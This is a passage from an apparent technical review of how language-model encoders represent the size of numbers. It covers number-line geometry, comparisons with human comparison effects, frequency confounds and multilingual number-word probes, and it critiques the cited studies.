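| Prototypes, bell curves | 57.9 | 58.6 | 1.8 | 679 |

Ordinary SkipGram gives roughly the same results as in the 2019 experiment. On average, the number closest in value ranks 144th, among the nearest 6% or so of vectors, but it is rarely the nearest. This average rank describes the coarse order better than a broad score does.

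The other rows show that the easiest vectors to decode are not always the best arranged. The vectors that contain only the logarithm of the value do best on the triples, but their decoding error is eight times that of the bell-curve vectors. The bell-curve vectors fail two in five strict tests, though some of those failures are probably minor, since an average rank of 1.8 means the correct number is usually first or second. Also, a network that decodes a logarithm has to turn small differences into large ones at the top of the range, where errors count most.

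Ties between equally distant numbers also complicate the scores. Vectors that pass a one-against-all test should pass the matching strict test too, yet the logarithm scores higher on the one-against-all test, presumably because the two tests handled ties differently.

Sundararaman, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for Numeracy-Preserving Word Embeddings*, used no training text and made the angle between two numbers' vectors proportional to the difference in their values. In the simplest version, the numbers from 0 to 10,000 would spread over a half-circle, so 799 and 800 would be 0.018 degrees apart and 71 and 710 would be 11.5 degrees apart. A version with more coordinates passed 96% of the one-against-all tests and more than 99% of the others. It passed every numeration test because it was designed to give "three" and "3" the same vector.

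With these vectors, a probe similar to the one used on BERT scored 0.96 on the largest-of-five task for numbers up to 9,999, compared with 0.52 for BERT. This is further evidence that much of BERT's shortfall came from its vectors rather than the probe.

*Learning Numeracy* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2021) links numbers in a chain by the relation "is less than" and trains vectors so that adding one fixed vector leads from each number in the chain to the next. A number that falls between two links gets a weighted average of their vectors. These vectors passed at least 99.5% of the tests at every difficulty for numbers up to 9,999. The tests are therefore easy for a method that is given the order of the numbers, and the difficulty is in learning that order from text.

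### What happens in encoders

No published study appears to have run these triples on BERT or a similar encoder. Jiang and colleagues left context-dependent vectors for future work, and the two later groups compared their vectors only with static or purpose-built ones. Running the triples on an encoder would require choosing a layer, a context and a way to combine sub-word pieces.

The nearest equivalent for BERT itself uses numbers from financial tweets. In *Probing Numerical Concepts in Financial Text with BERT Models*, Guo, Qiu and Chersoni (2024) used a method that requires no training. They drew a line from the vector of the smallest number in a category, such as percentages, to that of the largest, and ordered the other numbers by their position along it. BERT's last layer ordered 57% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and the average Spearman correlation with the true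 order was 0.42. These figures need caution because the two results for sums of money are hard to reconcile. Only 40% of pairs were in the right order, but the correlation was 0.60. The method also depends heavily on the two vectors that define the line.

Opitz and Michail (2026) provide broader evidence in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. They tested 24 models that turn a whole text into one vector and are trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. The models ranged from older ones based on BERT-type encoders to recent ones based on decoders. Opitz and Michail tested, for example, whether "2 meters" was more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters", and made such comparisons for lengths, masses, volumes and times. Unlike the question-and-answer triples of Deng and colleagues, these short phrases contain almost nothing except the number.

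The models were right in 68% of comparisons on average. The best reached 75%, and all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular model built on an encoder, reached 72%. The average falls between Naik and colleagues' strict and broad results, as we would expect if encoders had a similar coarse order, because the comparisons mix close and distant numbers. Opitz and Michail also measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For each of the four quantities, the average τ was lower on the range from 0 to 10 (0.28 to 0.33) than on the range up to 100,000 (0.36 to 0.45), which also fits a coarse order.

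Spelling seems to cause many of the errors. In the two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, 2.5 meters was more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, and the same was true of kilograms, liters and seconds. Whole numbers tended to be similar to other whole numbers, and decimals to other decimals. For pairs of whole numbers, the similarities from all-mpnet-base-v2 were more strongly associated with shared characters (41.9 out of 100) than with closeness in value (36.2). This gap is small, but it is larger for several other models. Spelling and value are also hard to separate, because numbers such as 12 and 13 are close in both.

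Opitz and Michail then tested whether irrelevant coordinates were making size information harder to detect. They trained a linear model to predict the physical distance from the absolute difference between two vectors in each coordinate, so that the trained distance could give more weight to coordinates that carried information about size. On phrases held back from training, average accuracy rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%. e5-large-v2 improved the most, from 68.0% to 74.3%, and five models got worse, some only slightly.

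This counts against the idea that a few coordinates hold the size and the rest obscure it, as in the toy model with odd and even numbers, but the vectors could still encode size in another form. A trained distance of this type can only change how much weight each coordinate gets. If size increases along a diagonal direction that involves hundreds of coordinates, taking the absolute difference in each one discards the signs needed to follow that direction. A linear probe on the original vectors keeps the signs, so it can recover a value that this distance misses.

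## What shape does the number line take inside an encoder?

Numbers that are roughly ordered by size could lie at even intervals along a line, sit closer together as they get larger, or follow a curve. Psychologists have asked the same question about people since the 1960s. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) applied the psychologists' tests to language models in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*.

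### Three effects in people

When people decide which of two digits is larger, their response times follow three patterns:

- Distance effect: as mentioned earlier, people take longer to compare numbers that are close together.
- Size effect: at the same distance, people compare small numbers faster, so 1 and 2 take less time than 8 and 9.
- Ratio effect: the time falls as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one rises, steeply at first and then more slowly.

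The traditional explanation is that people place both numbers on a mental number line and choose the one further to the right, which is easier when the two are far apart. Any such line would produce the distance effect, but the size effect requires one on which large numbers are closer together. On a logarithmic line, the gap between two numbers is the logarithm of their ratio. Using base-10 logarithms, the gap between 1 and 2 is 0.30, while the gap between 8 and 9 is 0.05. Because the gap depends only on the ratio, a logarithmic line also produces the ratio effect.

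### Similarity in place of response time

The models don't compare numbers in this test, and vectors have no response times, so Shah and colleagues assumed that numbers with more similar vectors would take longer to tell apart. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

Static word vectors provide some support for the assumption. In *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*, Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues (2026) asked 55 Italian students to compare numbers from 1 to 9. Distances between FastText vectors predicted the students' performance better than the numerical distances did.

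Shah and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 9 in three formats: "three", "Three" and "3". They tested BERT and RoBERTa, the encoder half of T5, the decoder GPT-2, and two models of other designs, BART and XLNet. They took vectors from all 12 layers of each model. Each input was a single token in every model, so splitting numbers into pieces could not affect the results. Their version of BERT ignores capital letters, so "three" and "Three" are the same input to it.

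For the distance effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs at the same distance, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a straight line. For the size effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs with the same smaller number and again fitted a line. For the ratio effect, they fitted a falling exponential curve, a·e^(−bx) + c, where x is the larger number divided by the smaller. The table gives the R² of these fits, averaged over layers.

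| Models and format | Distance | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models, all formats | 0.950 | 0.654 | 0.789 |
| All six models, digits | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.808 |
| All six models, lowercase words | 0.941 | 0.596 | 0.779 |
| BERT, digits | 0.944 | 0.851 | 0.757 |
| BERT, words | 0.976 | 0.803 | 0.906 |
| RoBERTa, digits | 0.964 | 0.783 | 0.746 |
| RoBERTa, lowercase words | 0.945 | 0.520 | 0.714 |

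Shah and colleagues conclude that the models show human-like distance and ratio effects in every format, but a size effect only for digits. The fits vary by layer. In BERT, the distance fit falls from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.89 in the last, while the size fit rises from 0.62 to 0.91 in layer 11. In the larger, 24-layer version of BERT, the distance fit is only 0.50 in the last layer.

### What the averages hide

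Each distance fit uses only eight averaged points. The point for distance 1 averages eight pairs, while the point for distance 8 is the single pair of 1 and 9. Averaging removes much of the scatter. If the 36 pairs deviated from the line independently and by similar amounts, a line that explained 80% of the variation among the pairs would explain about 94% among the eight averages. Anceresi and colleagues used individual pairs and found a correlation of 0.86 between FastText distance and numerical distance for digits, which corresponds to an R² of 0.74.

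Rescaling also hides how strong the effect is. A model whose similarities fall from 0.99 to 0.98 can score as well as one whose similarities fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A model can have a near-perfect distance fit and still fail strict contrastive tests, because the average similarity can fall steadily with distance even if 3 lies closer to 5 than to 4.

The size measure has a more serious flaw. The size effect concerns pairs at the same distance, but the averages mix distances. When the smaller number is 1, the distances run from 1 to 8 and average 4.5. When it is 8, the only pair is 8 and 9, at a distance of 1. If the smaller number is m, the average distance is (10 − m)/2. So if the numbers were evenly spaced and similarity fell by the same amount at every step, the average similarity would rise in a straight line with m, and the fit would have an R² of 1 even without compression.

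Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, guarded against a similar artefact in human data by estimating the distance and size effects together. Shah and colleagues did not, so their size scores are not evidence of a logarithmic number line. A low score is also weak evidence against one, because the point for m = 8 depends on a single pair and one oddly placed number can spoil the fit.

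The ratio effect is also hard to separate from the distance effect in this range. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.84 between distance and the ratio of the smaller number to the larger over the pairs from 1 to 9. The exponential curve would still reach an R² of about 0.72 if the numbers were evenly spaced, and RoBERTa's scores are hardly any better. BERT's 0.91 on number words is clearly higher and is the experiment's best hint of compression, although its score on digits is only 0.76.

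### Flattening the vectors onto one line

Shah and colleagues also looked for a number line more directly, with multidimensional scaling. This method places items in a few dimensions so that the distances between all pairs match the original distances as closely as possible. They used one dimension, put 1 on the left, and calculated the correlation between the nine positions and the logarithms of 1 to 9.

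The average correlation was 0.56 across the six models, 0.57 for RoBERTa and 0.37 for BERT. In BERT it was 0.74 in the first layer but −0.01 in layer 11 and −0.24 in layer 12. BERT's best size fit was also in layer 11, which is further reason to doubt that the size fit measures a compressed line. The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters averaged 0.55.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Random positions, flipped where necessary to put 1 in the left half, would have an average correlation of about 0.2. Evenly spaced numbers would have a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithms, so a very high correlation could not show that the line was logarithmic.

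Still, the vectors may be ordered even when the correlation is low. They may follow a curve through many dimensions that cannot be flattened onto a line without putting some numbers in the wrong place. A few numbers also accounted for much of the deviation. With digits as input, 9 was furthest from its expected position on average, followed by 2. Shah and colleagues suggest that 9 may be unusual because shops favour it in prices, and note that 2 has a special status even in languages with very few number words.

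### The same numbers inside sentences

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, repeated the three tests with numbers in sentences, such as "I have a total of 3 apples." They wrote sentences for several tasks, including counting, comparison, arithmetic and order, and took vectors from a layer about three quarters of the way through each model. BERT had near-perfect distance and ratio fits and a stable size fit across these tasks.

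Hu and colleagues also checked whether the numbers kept the same layout across tasks. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the nine vectors from one task to match those from another as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. Across all their models, the mismatch averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers.

Some of this order may come from the sentences. In "The number after two is three," BERT can use "two" when it computes the vector for "three", which would make the vectors of neighbouring numbers more similar. Sentences like the one about apples lack this cue, so BERT's good fits there are better evidence. The size test again used the smaller number of each pair, so it may have the same flaw as the 2023 version.

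### Maps of ALBERT's input vectors

Wennberg and Henter instead studied the vectors that ALBERT looks up for each token before its first layer. They used eight versions of the model, in four sizes, each at an earlier and a later stage of training. These vectors are the same in every context, so the results describe the encoder's starting representations, not its output.

They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the vectors. PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions gives a flat map. Unlike a probe, PCA is not given the numbers' values. If the numbers appear in order along the first direction, then size, or something closely related to it, accounts for the largest differences between their vectors.

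The first map covered the numbers from 0 to 20 and showed separate clusters for digits and words. Hu and colleagues found a similar arrangement in BERT, where digits and words were in different regions but shared a layout. In ALBERT, the order was only approximate. Zero and twenty were out of place in both clusters, and the numbers above ten were closer together than those below.

Three further maps gave similar results:

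- The numbers from 0 to 100, in digits, roughly followed a horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together. Round numbers lay nearer the middle of the map than their neighbours, as did 25, 75 and numbers divisible by 2 several times over.
- The words from "hundred" to "trillion" were in the right order along the first direction in all eight versions. The gap between "hundred" and "thousand" was always the smallest, as it would be on a logarithmic scale, where it is a third of each later gap.
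- The words from "first" to "tenth" were in the right order up to "seventh". The gaps shrank as the numbers grew, and the last three words were close together and often out of order.

It is reassuring that the eight versions agree, but they all share one design. Wennberg and Henter also judged the maps by eye. They describe the spacing as closer to logarithmic than to linear but did not fit either scale to it, and a two-dimensional map leaves out all the other dimensions.

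### Why the line bends

The horseshoe may look like a defect, since it brings the smallest and largest numbers closer together than a straight line would. But Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show mathematically how a perfectly regular sequence can produce one. Suppose that how strongly two items are associated in text depends only on the distance between them and falls off exponentially. If the items have positions x from −1 to 1, their static word vectors have these coordinates in the directions that PCA finds:

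a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …

The values of k increase, so each wave is shorter than the one before. Suppose for simplicity that k₁ is π/2, k₂ is π and both heights are 1. The smallest item is at (−1, −1), the middle one at (0, 1) and the largest at (1, −1), so the points trace an arch. The items are still in order along the arch, and the first coordinate rises from one end to the other. A linear probe can therefore recover an item's position from such a curve, and Karkada and colleagues show that the probe becomes more precise as it uses more waves.

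They confirmed the predicted shapes for months and for years of history, both in word vectors and in large language models. They mention number lines as another example of such a sequence, so the theory plausibly explains ALBERT's horseshoe. However, it doesn't explain why large numbers crowd together. Such an arch is symmetrical, and both ends are equally crowded along its first direction. In ALBERT, "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" are crowded but "first", "second" and "third" are not.

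### Could word frequency compress the line?

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) counted number words up to 99 in books in six languages and found that frequency falls roughly with the square of the number. By that rule, 20 appears sixteen times as often as 80. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found a slower decline in web text, with an exponent of 0.77 instead of 2 for whole numbers up to 1,000.

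Frequency could make large numbers look crowded even if the model had learned nothing about their size. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity between BERT's vectors understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. If this holds for numbers, 1 and 2 will look less similar than 8 and 9 because they are more common, and this will look like a size effect. ALBERT's maps do not depend on cosines, but frequency could still affect them. Training adjusts a token's input vector mainly when the token appears in the text, so rare numbers get fewer updates that could separate their vectors.

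The round numbers in ALBERT's map are good evidence that frequency matters. Pajot and colleagues found that multiples of 10 and 5 are more common than their neighbours, as are numbers with small factors, such as 24 and 36. Largely the same kinds of number lie near the middle of ALBERT's horseshoe. If size alone determined the layout, 30 would lie on the curve between 29 and 31. Wennberg and Henter suggest that frequency may explain both the position of round numbers and the crowding of large ones. But round numbers are also used as approximations, which could set their vectors apart regardless of frequency.

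Frequency probably doesn't explain the whole layout, though. Cacioli studied 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in two decoders, Llama and Mistral. This range tests compression much better than 1 to 9, because a logarithmic line looks very different from an evenly spaced one over three orders of magnitude. In Llama, the distances between vectors had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with differences between the numbers themselves. Cacioli repeated the analysis with 26 nouns of similar frequency to the numbers. The distances between the nouns barely correlated with frequency (0.04 to 0.17) but did correlate with meaning (0.41 to 0.66).

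This is good evidence that frequency differences alone do not put words in order, but weaker evidence that frequency plays no part in the spacing of numbers. Nouns differ in meaning in so many ways that a modest effect of frequency could easily go unnoticed, whereas numbers are much more alike. The models were also decoders, and nobody appears to have run the same control on an encoder.

Frequency may also explain the size effect in people, who get more practice with common numbers, without a logarithmic number line. Krajcsi and colleagues taught students new symbols for the numbers 1 to 9 and had them compare the symbols. When every symbol appeared equally often, the students showed a distance effect but no size effect. Students who saw small numbers more often, as people do in everyday life, did show a size effect. The groups were small, with 14 and 13 students, but the difference between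 them was clear. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, still treat the question as one between two competing models, so a human-like size effect in an encoder would not show that it has a logarithmic line.

The frequency and logarithmic-line explanations may be compatible. A system with limited capacity does best if it represents common values more finely than rare ones, and when small numbers are far more common, the best arrangement is approximately logarithmic. On this account, which Cacioli favours, a model learns a compressed line because of how often numbers appear, and the compression is a real property of how it represents size. To test this, researchers would have to do with a model what Krajcsi and colleagues did with students, by training it on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones and checking whether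 the compression disappears.

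## Do multilingual encoders know what number words are worth in different languages?

Nearly all the experiments so far used digits or English number words. The task is harder for a multilingual encoder, because languages form their number words in different ways. The best-known one, multilingual BERT, has the same design as BERT-base but was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, according to *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, a description by its distributor, Hugging Face. The main evidence on size comes from *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Johnson, Mak and colleagues, 2020), which tested three multilingual encoders.

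### Ninety-seven in four languages

The four languages in their experiment build the number 97 as follows:

| Language | Name of 97 | Literal parts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | ninety-seven | nine-ty, seven | 9 × 10 + 7 |
| French | quatre-vingt-dix-sept | four, twenty, ten, seven | 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 |
| Danish | syvoghalvfems | seven, and, half-fifth | 7 + 4½ × 20 |
| Japanese | 九十七 | nine, ten, seven | 9 × 10 + 7 |

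The Danish word is the hardest to break into parts. "Halvfems" is short for "half-fifth times twenty", and "half-fifth" is an old way of saying four and a half. Comrie, in *Datapoint Danish / Numeral Bases*, explains the Danish word for 50 in the same way, as half of the third twenty. French counts in tens up to 69, forms 70 to 79 by adding 10 to 19 to sixty, and counts up from four twenties for 80 to 99.

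*Number transcoding in bilinguals* distinguishes two kinds of irregularity, both of which occur in Danish. One is a change of base, as in French, and the other is a reversed order of tens and units, as in German, where 42 is "two-and-forty".

There is some evidence that regular number names are easier for children. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* describes a classic study in which Chinese four- and five-year-olds could generally count to 40, while American children of the same age barely reached 15. Schools and families also differ between countries, so *Does the transparency of the counting system affect children's numerical abilities?* (Dowker and Roberts, 2015) compared two groups within Wales, 20 pupils taught in Welsh, which has regular number names, and 20 taught in English. The groups did equally well at arithmetic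 overall, but the pupils taught in Welsh were better at estimating where numbers belong on a line. The order of tens and units within a number word matters too. *Intransparent German number words complicate transcoding* reports that German-speaking children made more errors than Japanese-speaking children when converting between number words and digits, and that many of these errors reflected the reversed order of tens and units in German.

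A regular system might also be easier for an encoder, because there is less to learn. Japanese builds every number from 0 to 999 out of 12 characters, while English needs 29 words, not counting "and". But a regular system reuses its parts, so their order matters more. The Japanese names for 24 (二十四, two-ten-four) and 42 (四十二, four-ten-two) contain the same three characters. "Twenty-four" and "forty-two" share no words, so a probe could learn a value for each English word and add the values without using their order. An encoder that represented the words but not their order would do worse on Japanese than on English for numbers below 100.

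It is also unclear how to measure regularity. French needs only 23 words for the numbers up to 999, fewer than English, even though its system looks more complicated. Rubehn, Rzymski and colleagues (2025) analysed the names of 1 to 40 in 25 languages in *Annotating and Inferring Compositional Structures in Numeral Systems Across Languages*. Mandarin used 10 distinct parts and Hindi used 48. They also measured how often each part recurs and how much its form varies, but could not say whether such measures can be combined into a single complexity score.

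### Two tasks for three encoders

Besides multilingual BERT, Johnson and colleagues tested the 100-language version of XLM and a multilingual DistilBERT, a smaller model that its developers trained to imitate multilingual BERT. They froze each encoder and trained a probe with one hidden layer. All numbers were between 0 and 999 and spelled out in words. There were two tasks:

- Well-formedness: the probe has to decide whether a number name is valid. "Five hundred" is valid, but "fifty-five two hundred" is not.
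- Comparison: the probe has to say which of two numbers is larger, for example "twelve" or "fifteen".

To make invalid names, they joined two valid ones or inserted one into the other, as in "two fifty-five hundred". No invalid name was longer than the longest valid one, so the probe couldn't reject names just for being very long.

Each task had one version with bare number names and another with the names in sentences, such as "There are seven hundred and eighty-six books in the library". The sentences used 11 frames, and native speakers checked the translations. Both sentences in a comparison used the same frame, so only the numbers differed. Each version had 30,000 training examples, 10,000 tuning examples and 10,000 test examples per language.

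They left out digits on purpose, because a model might otherwise succeed by matching number words to numerals. As a result, the experiment cannot show whether an encoder has trouble with size in general or only with number words. In the 2019 probes, English BERT did far worse on number words than on digits.

### Valid names are easier than values

All three encoders did better than chance on the well-formedness task in all four languages, and DistilBERT sometimes reached 100%. The probes mostly failed to reach high accuracy on the comparison task. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the frozen vectors contain enough information to judge whether a number name is valid but generally not enough to compare values. Fine-tuning, however, raised accuracy above 95% on both tasks.

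Probes always did better on number names alone than on sentences in the first task, and at least as well in the second. This was surprising, since the encoders were trained on sentences. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the other words in a sentence add noise, which makes the number harder to find.

They loosely expected accuracy to be highest in Japanese, lower in English and Danish, and lowest in French. The actual order varied by task and by whether the number names appeared alone or in sentences.

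The good scores on well-formedness are weak evidence that the encoders represent how number names are put together. In "fifty-five two hundred", "five" comes right before "two", which never happens in a valid English name below 1,000. A probe that detects such impossible pairs can reject many invalid names without information about the rest of the structure. The encoders probably represent which words occur next to each other, because training to predict hidden words teaches them this. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that surface patterns may have helped on this task.

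The test data may also have overlapped too much with the training data. Only 1,000 valid names exist between 0 and 999, so if half of the 50,000 bare examples were valid, each name appeared about 25 times on average, and nearly every valid name in the test had already appeared in training. If far fewer than half were valid, a probe could score highly by calling everything invalid. Some labels were probably also wrong. "Five hundred six" is normal in American English, but the software that spelled out the numbers adds "and", so the shorter form would apparently count as invalid.

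### How hard was the comparison task?

The comparison task required very little knowledge of how number names work. Johnson and colleagues paired the numbers at random, and two random numbers below 1,000 have different hundreds digits 90% of the time. A probe that used only the hundreds digit, and chose at random when the digits matched, would be right 95% of the time without any information that "halvfems" means 90 or "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" means 97.

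An even simpler shortcut is the length of the name. Johnson and colleagues mention that longer names tend to stand for larger numbers, mostly because numbers from 100 upwards need extra words. About 18% of random pairs have one number below 100 and one above. A probe that checked only for the word "hundred" would get all of these right and half of the rest, or 59% in total. A score slightly above 50% is therefore no evidence that an encoder represents size.

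The 30,000 training pairs also contain each number about 60 times on average, so the test pairs were mostly new combinations of numbers the probes had been trained on. Wallace and colleagues used a harder test, with only numbers left out of training. Given the advantages the probes had here, their poor comparison scores are striking.

The probe, however, may partly explain the poor scores. Johnson and colleagues list the standard Hugging Face programs for classifying texts, which normally take a pair of texts as one input and pass only the vector from the first position to the classifier. If they used the programs this way, the encoder had to fit both numbers into one vector. In BERT, the first position holds a special token, whose vector is an unreliable summary of the input before fine-tuning. The probe of Wallace and colleagues received a separate vector for each number and could compare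 them directly. So the vectors of the number words may still contain their sizes, even if the first vector doesn't record which number is larger.

Training may also have been too slow. Johnson and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, after trying values up to 0.0001. Rates this low are typical for fine-tuning a whole model, where large updates could destroy what the model has learned. A new probe starts from random weights and usually needs a higher rate.

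### Does model size explain the differences?

Multilingual BERT did much worse than the other two encoders, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points in French. Johnson and colleagues suggest that model size explains the gap. They list 110 million parameters (adjustable weights) for BERT, 134 million for DistilBERT and about 550 million for XLM, and say that performance rises with the number of parameters.

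The figure of 110 million parameters for BERT is wrong because it is the size of English BERT, as Abdaoui, Pradel and Sigel (2020) explain in *Load What You Need*. Multilingual BERT has the same architecture but a vocabulary of 119,000 entries instead of 30,000, which brings it to 178 million. Hugging Face's *Model Card for DistilBERT base multilingual (cased)* gives nearly the same number, 177 million, and confirms the figure of 134 million for DistilBERT. For XLM, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) gives 570 million.

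| Encoder | Parameters according to Johnson and colleagues | Parameters according to the other sources | Layers | Coordinates per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 134 million | 134–135 million | 6 | 768 |
| Multilingual BERT | 110 million | 172–178 million | 12 | 768 |
| XLM, 100 languages | about 550 million | 570 million | 16 | 1,280 |

DistilBERT is therefore the smallest of the three, yet it consistently beat multilingual BERT. It is even smaller relative to multilingual BERT without the vocabulary, which only stores a starting vector for each token. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that multilingual BERT has 86 million parameters in its layers and 92 million in its vocabulary. DistilBERT has half as many layers of the same width, so its layers contain about 43 million parameters.

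The largest model did not always perform best. DistilBERT did best on well-formedness in most cases, ahead of XLM. When the task was to compare bare number names, XLM did best only in Japanese and English.

DistilBERT is not a better encoder in general, either. Abdaoui and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT and multilingual BERT on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in 15 languages. DistilBERT averaged 59.7% and multilingual BERT 65.8%. It would be odd if copying multilingual BERT into a smaller model had damaged most of its abilities but improved how it represents number words.

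A difference between the probes is a more likely explanation. The Hugging Face program for BERT passes the first vector through an extra layer that BERT's developers trained to judge whether one sentence follows another. In the program for DistilBERT, the corresponding layer starts untrained and is trained with the classifier. If Johnson and colleagues froze BERT's extra layer with the rest of the encoder, its probe had far fewer trainable weights than DistilBERT's. XLM's vectors also have more coordinates, so its probe has more inputs. The experiment cannot separate these effects from differences in what the encoders represent.

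### Were the languages in the right order?

Johnson and colleagues expected French to be hardest because of its base of twenty, but they overlooked that the Danish words for tens also come from counting in twenties. WALS's *Numeral Bases*, part of an atlas of the world's languages, puts 22 of 196 languages in a hybrid group that mixes twenties and tens. Comrie places Danish in this group but classifies French as decimal in *Datapoint French / Numeral Bases*. Grambank's *Feature GB335*, from another language database, instead counts French as having a base-twenty system, for 80 and 90. So the use of twenties was not a good reason to group Danish with English as easier than French.

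Still, the base-20 origin of Danish number words may not make much difference to an encoder. "Halvfems" always means 90, and an encoder can learn that from context, as it can with "ninety", without learning that the word comes from 4½ × 20. In French the calculation is still visible, and the same part can play different roles. "Quatre" adds 4 in "vingt-quatre" (24) but multiplies 20 by 4 in "quatre-vingts" (80). Danish also puts units before tens, which could be a bigger obstacle than its use of base 20.

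How a tokenizer splits number names may matter more than either. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer separates every Japanese kanji character, so 九十七 (97) splits into its three meaningful parts. In Danish, 97 is one long word, which the tokenizer probably breaks up, and the pieces may not match "syv", "og" and "halvfems". Rubehn and colleagues trained WordPiece, BERT's splitting method, on short lists of number names. Its splits scored 0.36 out of 1 for agreement with the meaningful parts, against 0.74 for a method designed to find such parts. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary comes from far more text, so its splits could be better or worse.

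Johnson and colleagues argue that the structure of the languages probably had little effect, because the ranking of the encoders was more consistent than the ranking of the languages. That doesn't follow if the probes produced the consistent ranking. Four languages are also too few to isolate the effect of regularity, since they differ in how much text the encoders saw and how often that text spells numbers out.

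They also consider whether number words were too rare in Wikipedia, which often uses digits, but reject this because rare words should have hurt both tasks. But a model may need only a few examples to learn that "hundred" follows "five", while it has to learn the size of "five hundred" from many different contexts. Rare number words could therefore explain poor comparison scores even when the probes do well at recognizing valid number names.

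### Do different languages share one number line?

Johnson and colleagues tested each language separately, so their results don't show whether English "seven" and French "sept" have similar vectors. Researchers could check by training a comparison probe on English number words and testing it on French ones, but nobody appears to have done this. No newer study appears to have probed multilingual encoders for the size of number words, and recent work on number words and numeral scripts has mostly tested decoders.

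In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that decoders represent different languages and notations similarly in their middle layers. They compared sums and products in digits with the same expressions in English words. The vectors for "5+3" and "five plus three" were more similar than those of expressions with different values. This is unsurprising if each digit's vector is already close to that of its English word. More interestingly, "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value but shares no numbers with it.

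Wu and colleagues then gave Llama 3 unfinished equations. As the model computed the missing digit, its vectors passed through the region of the English number words before reaching that of the digits. They also found that English and Chinese sentences had more similar vectors when they were translations of each other than when they were unrelated, mainly in the middle layers. They did not test number words in languages other than English. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), which also studied English-centred models, leaves open whether its findings hold for models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese, which often group large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands.

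Script may limit how much of a model's internal representation languages share. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for units in Llama and Gemma that were active mainly for one language. When they rewrote Hindi in Latin letters, largely different units became active. For languages that don't normally use Latin letters, the overlap between the units for the original and rewritten versions was typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma and colleagues picked units that distinguish languages, and a model can have such units alongside shared ones, so their result is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues. They did not study numbers, but their result is a reason to test 97 in kanji and in Latin letters separately.

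### The same digits in another script

Numeral scripts offer a cleaner comparison than number words. In Hindi's Devanagari script, 1729 is written १७२९, with different signs for the digits but the same order and base. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested four large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 336 arithmetic problems rewritten in 20 scripts. These models generate answers, so the study measured how well they could calculate with the numbers, not how their vectors were arranged.

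The models converted the digits into ordinary ones with average accuracy between 77% and 92%, but their accuracy at arithmetic was about 66–87% lower than with ordinary digits. Naming the script did not help. A list in the prompt showing which sign stood for which digit helped most. So a model can have access to the value of a digit and still fail to use it in a calculation.

Splitting digits into more tokens explains only part of the loss. Reddy and colleagues estimated that each extra token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. After adjusting for this, the odds for Perso-Arabic digits were still only about 28% of those for ordinary digits, and the odds for Chinese numerals only 3%. They also kept ordinary digits but changed the punctuation, for example from 922,436.38 to 922.436,38, as is common in continental Europe. Accuracy dropped for unfamiliar formats too.

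Newer decoders may have overcome some of these problems. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) still described language models as extremely poor at puzzles about unfamiliar number systems. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages with different rules for naming numbers, some of which put units before tens, as German does. They gave models a few dozen examples and asked for the names of 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly, but Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no mistakes, and those few came from faults in the answer key and the examples. This result is little evidence about the vectors of frozen encoders, which do not generate text or work through a problem, but it does show that irregular number names are not an obstacle for transformers in general.

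### What could bring number words together?

A toy experiment suggests how two languages might come to share vectors for numbers. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small one-layer transformers on arithmetic in two invented languages with no symbols in common. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then wrapped around, so 112 + 1 gave 0.

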